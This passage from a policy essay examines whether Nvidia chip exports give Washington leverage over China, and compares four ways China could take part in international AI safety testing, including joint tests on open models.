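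Beijing was slow to accept Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. Two weeks after Washington allowed H20 exports to China, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip that China can buy under licence. He thought Chinese buyers were holding back while the country built its own chip industry, which he called "probably many years behind".

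On the figures Anthropic cites, he is right about the gap. If Huawei's 2026 output is 4% of Nvidia's in processing performance, Washington could match everything Huawei makes this year by licensing 4% of Nvidia's output for sale to China. The forecast for 2027 is 2%, so licensing 2% would be enough that year. Few inducements would give China so much while requiring so little of the United States, but only if China wants Nvidia's chips.

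Analysts disagree about whether it does. McGuire thinks it does, while MacCarthy thinks Beijing now prefers Huawei. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that more restrictions will only speed up self-sufficiency, though those in state media would have reason to say so even if the controls hurt badly. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese companies working around the shortage of compute by using other hardware and open models.

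Some of this disagreement comes from treating Chinese companies and their government as one. Chinese AI companies clearly want American chips, since some have smuggled them or rented them abroad. The government may want them too, but it has put independence first whenever Washington has offered it a choice. Only the government can admit inspectors, so the leverage chips provide depends on how much the government wants them.

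Orders may be weak for other reasons. The H200 conditions are burdensome, buyers may suspect tampering after a compulsory American laboratory test, and until November they could rent better chips in other countries. The rule on foreign data centres should help distinguish these explanations. Most of the large rented clusters should have closed or obtained licences by around the middle of February 2027, when the grace period for existing centres ends. If Chinese companies then order H200s in quantity and Beijing lets them, the chips are worth something in a negotiation, but if orders stay low, MacCarthy is probably right.

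The question is hypothetical for now, because nobody in power is offering the trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it had in 2024. Amodei's November plan keeps the restrictions on chips, and Bessent presents the military pledge as unrelated to competition. Chip denial may well slow Chinese companies, but for it to work as leverage, Washington would also have to say what China could do to get the chips, and it has not.

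### Four forms of entry

China could take part in testing without getting any chips. Each form of entry below resembles one that governments have used before.

| Form | Who proposes it | What China would gain | What the other side would risk | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer or associate in the safety network | Adan and colleagues | Early sight of test methods and a voice, but no vote | Leaks of successful attacks on models | CoCom's 1992 forum with its former targets |
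| Adherence to published test standards | Nobody formally, though Sheehan's "safety in parallel" is close | Credibility for Chinese models abroad | Promises that nobody checks | China's promise to follow the missile group's guidelines |
| Joint testing on one narrow risk | Xiao Qian and other Chinese experts; Sheehan would share test methods | Standing as an equal | Tests that double as training material | The 1988 nuclear test measurements |
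| Bilateral channel | Beall, Singer and, since November, Amodei | Warning of American accidents | Safety talks that turn into bargaining over chips | American–Soviet arms talks outside CoCom |

An observer's seat would be the easiest role for the network to offer, but China would probably find it the hardest to accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out Chinese conditions just after Trump's arrival in Beijing. She favoured exchanges on testing methods, red-teaming and incident reports, provided they were reciprocal. But she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone, and that AI governance must not become a closed club. An observer would listen while ten other governments decided. Russia faced a similar choice in 1994 and asked for a completely new body.

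Adherence requires less of everyone. Beijing could tell CAICT to follow the network's guidance on benchmarks and record-keeping, and Chinese companies selling models in Africa or Southeast Asia could then point to a test that buyers recognise. China kept its promise to the missile group better on complete missiles, which are hard to hide, than on parts. Published models are more like complete missiles because outsiders can examine them. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that removing cyberattack material from its training had cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so any institute in the network can now run its own hacking test on it, which would be impossible if Moonshot had kept the model private.

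Joint testing best fits the conditions Chinese experts have set. Xiao Qian calls a sweeping agreement between China and the United States unrealistic and would start with exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on particular risks. The organisers could copy the 1988 plan in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same two nuclear explosions with their own instruments. China and the United States would each test the same two open models, one Chinese and one American. They would agree in advance on the tasks, the number of attempts and what counts as success, run the tests separately and then compare the results. Neither would have to hand over anything unpublished.

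They would also have to decide how closely the two sets of results should match. Suppose a model's true success rate on hacking tasks is 81%, and each laboratory tests it on 100 tasks drawn at random from the same large pool. Two honest laboratories could easily differ by up to 11 percentage points by chance alone, which is more than the whole improvement Moonshot reported. With 1,000 tasks each, that range falls to about 3.4 points, and a larger difference would probably mean that the laboratories had done something differently. Finding the cause would teach both sides more about testing than another exchange of documents.

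Choosing which risk to test is harder. Both governments' intelligence agencies hack, so each would hold back its best methods in a hacking test. Biology would also be difficult, even though both governments fear that terrorists could use engineered pathogens, because some of the test questions would be dangerous to share. Singer would keep specialist biology out of any exchange. The first joint test might therefore use hacking tasks from public competitions, which reveal nothing secret. That test would not measure the worst danger, and neither did the 1988 experiment, which checked a limit that both sides said they were already obeying.

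Chinese and American experts have done some of the preparation for joint testing in unofficial talks. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants from the two countries worked through cases to sort AI risks into tiers and compared what each side meant by "loss of control", according to a 2025 summary by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Thirteen rounds of talks had not produced a joint test, probably because one would need the involvement of government officials.

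The bilateral channel already exists formally. Unlike the network, it gives Beijing a direct line to the government that oversees most frontier AI companies. But it excludes the network's other members, so a Japanese or Kenyan official might learn of a dangerous Chinese model later than Bessent does. The channel also depends on relations between Washington and Beijing. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the cyber talks that Biden and Putin began in 2021.

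Of the four, a joint test on open models would give the most information for the least exposure, and the two governments could arrange it through their existing dialogue. An observer's seat would mean more after that test, because the members would then know whether Chinese testers were competent and candid.

### What a coalition can write down now

A coalition that wants the option of including China later can make some choices before China joins, because China would have a say in them afterward.

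The first step is to write down the conditions for entry. China's application to the missile group has been undecided since 2004, whereas any buyer could read the nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule and know which inspections to accept. The safety network might similarly require an applicant's testers to reproduce the members' results on a common open model and publish results for their own country's leading models. A foreign institute can check both. A condition about repression, as in Amodei's June plan, would leave Beijing unsure what it had to do, and the members would disagree about whether it had complied.

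The safety network appears to have no written conditions for joining. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation has none either, so joining is easy but gives other members no information about the newcomer. The American chip rules set conditions for buying an H200, but none concerns how a Chinese laboratory tests its models.

The second choice is the decision rule, and Russia's seat in Wassenaar shows the harm a bad one can do. If the safety network admitted China as an eleventh member and decided by a two-thirds majority, a proposal would need eight votes, so China would need three allies to block it. Before China joined, the members would also have to adopt a procedure for suspending a member, since afterwards Beijing could campaign against it from inside. The network's guidance is not binding, so even a veto would do limited damage for now, but it would matter much more if members began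 to rely on one another's test results. China's own organisation takes a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, so it has thought about this more than the network seems to have.

Third, a coalition can keep the people who test models separate from the people who restrict chip exports. Internationally they are still separate, because the safety network controls no exports. In the United States, however, the Commerce Department contains both NIST, which runs the American testing centre, and BIS, which writes the chip controls. A Chinese engineer who described her laboratory's computers to the testing centre would have reason to assume that BIS would hear about it. Britain's AI Security Institute answers to the science ministry, while the trade ministry issues export licences, so London would be a more plausible host for a first joint test. Kenya belongs to both the safety network and China's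 organisation, and could carry results between them.

Amodei's June plan would undo this separation by putting chips and safety rules in a single coalition. That would strengthen China's incentive to join, but if the Chinese government refused the terms on chips, it would have no channel left for discussing testing. His November position avoids this problem by keeping a separate channel for safety.

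Finally, founders can set dates for reviewing their agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for a review conference after five years and a decision after 25 on whether to extend it, so states unhappy with its terms knew when they could next raise them. The UN dialogue meets every year, but the chip controls have no date on which Washington must consider whether China has earned better terms. Washington has instead changed the controls at short notice, for reasons that had little to do with China's conduct on safety.

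The trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi may settle its future at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet again in mid-December. Because the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs at the summit could interrupt it before the incident channel has any staff. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. Officials could start one by agreeing in Miami on dates for the next several rounds of the dialogue, whatever happens to the truce.
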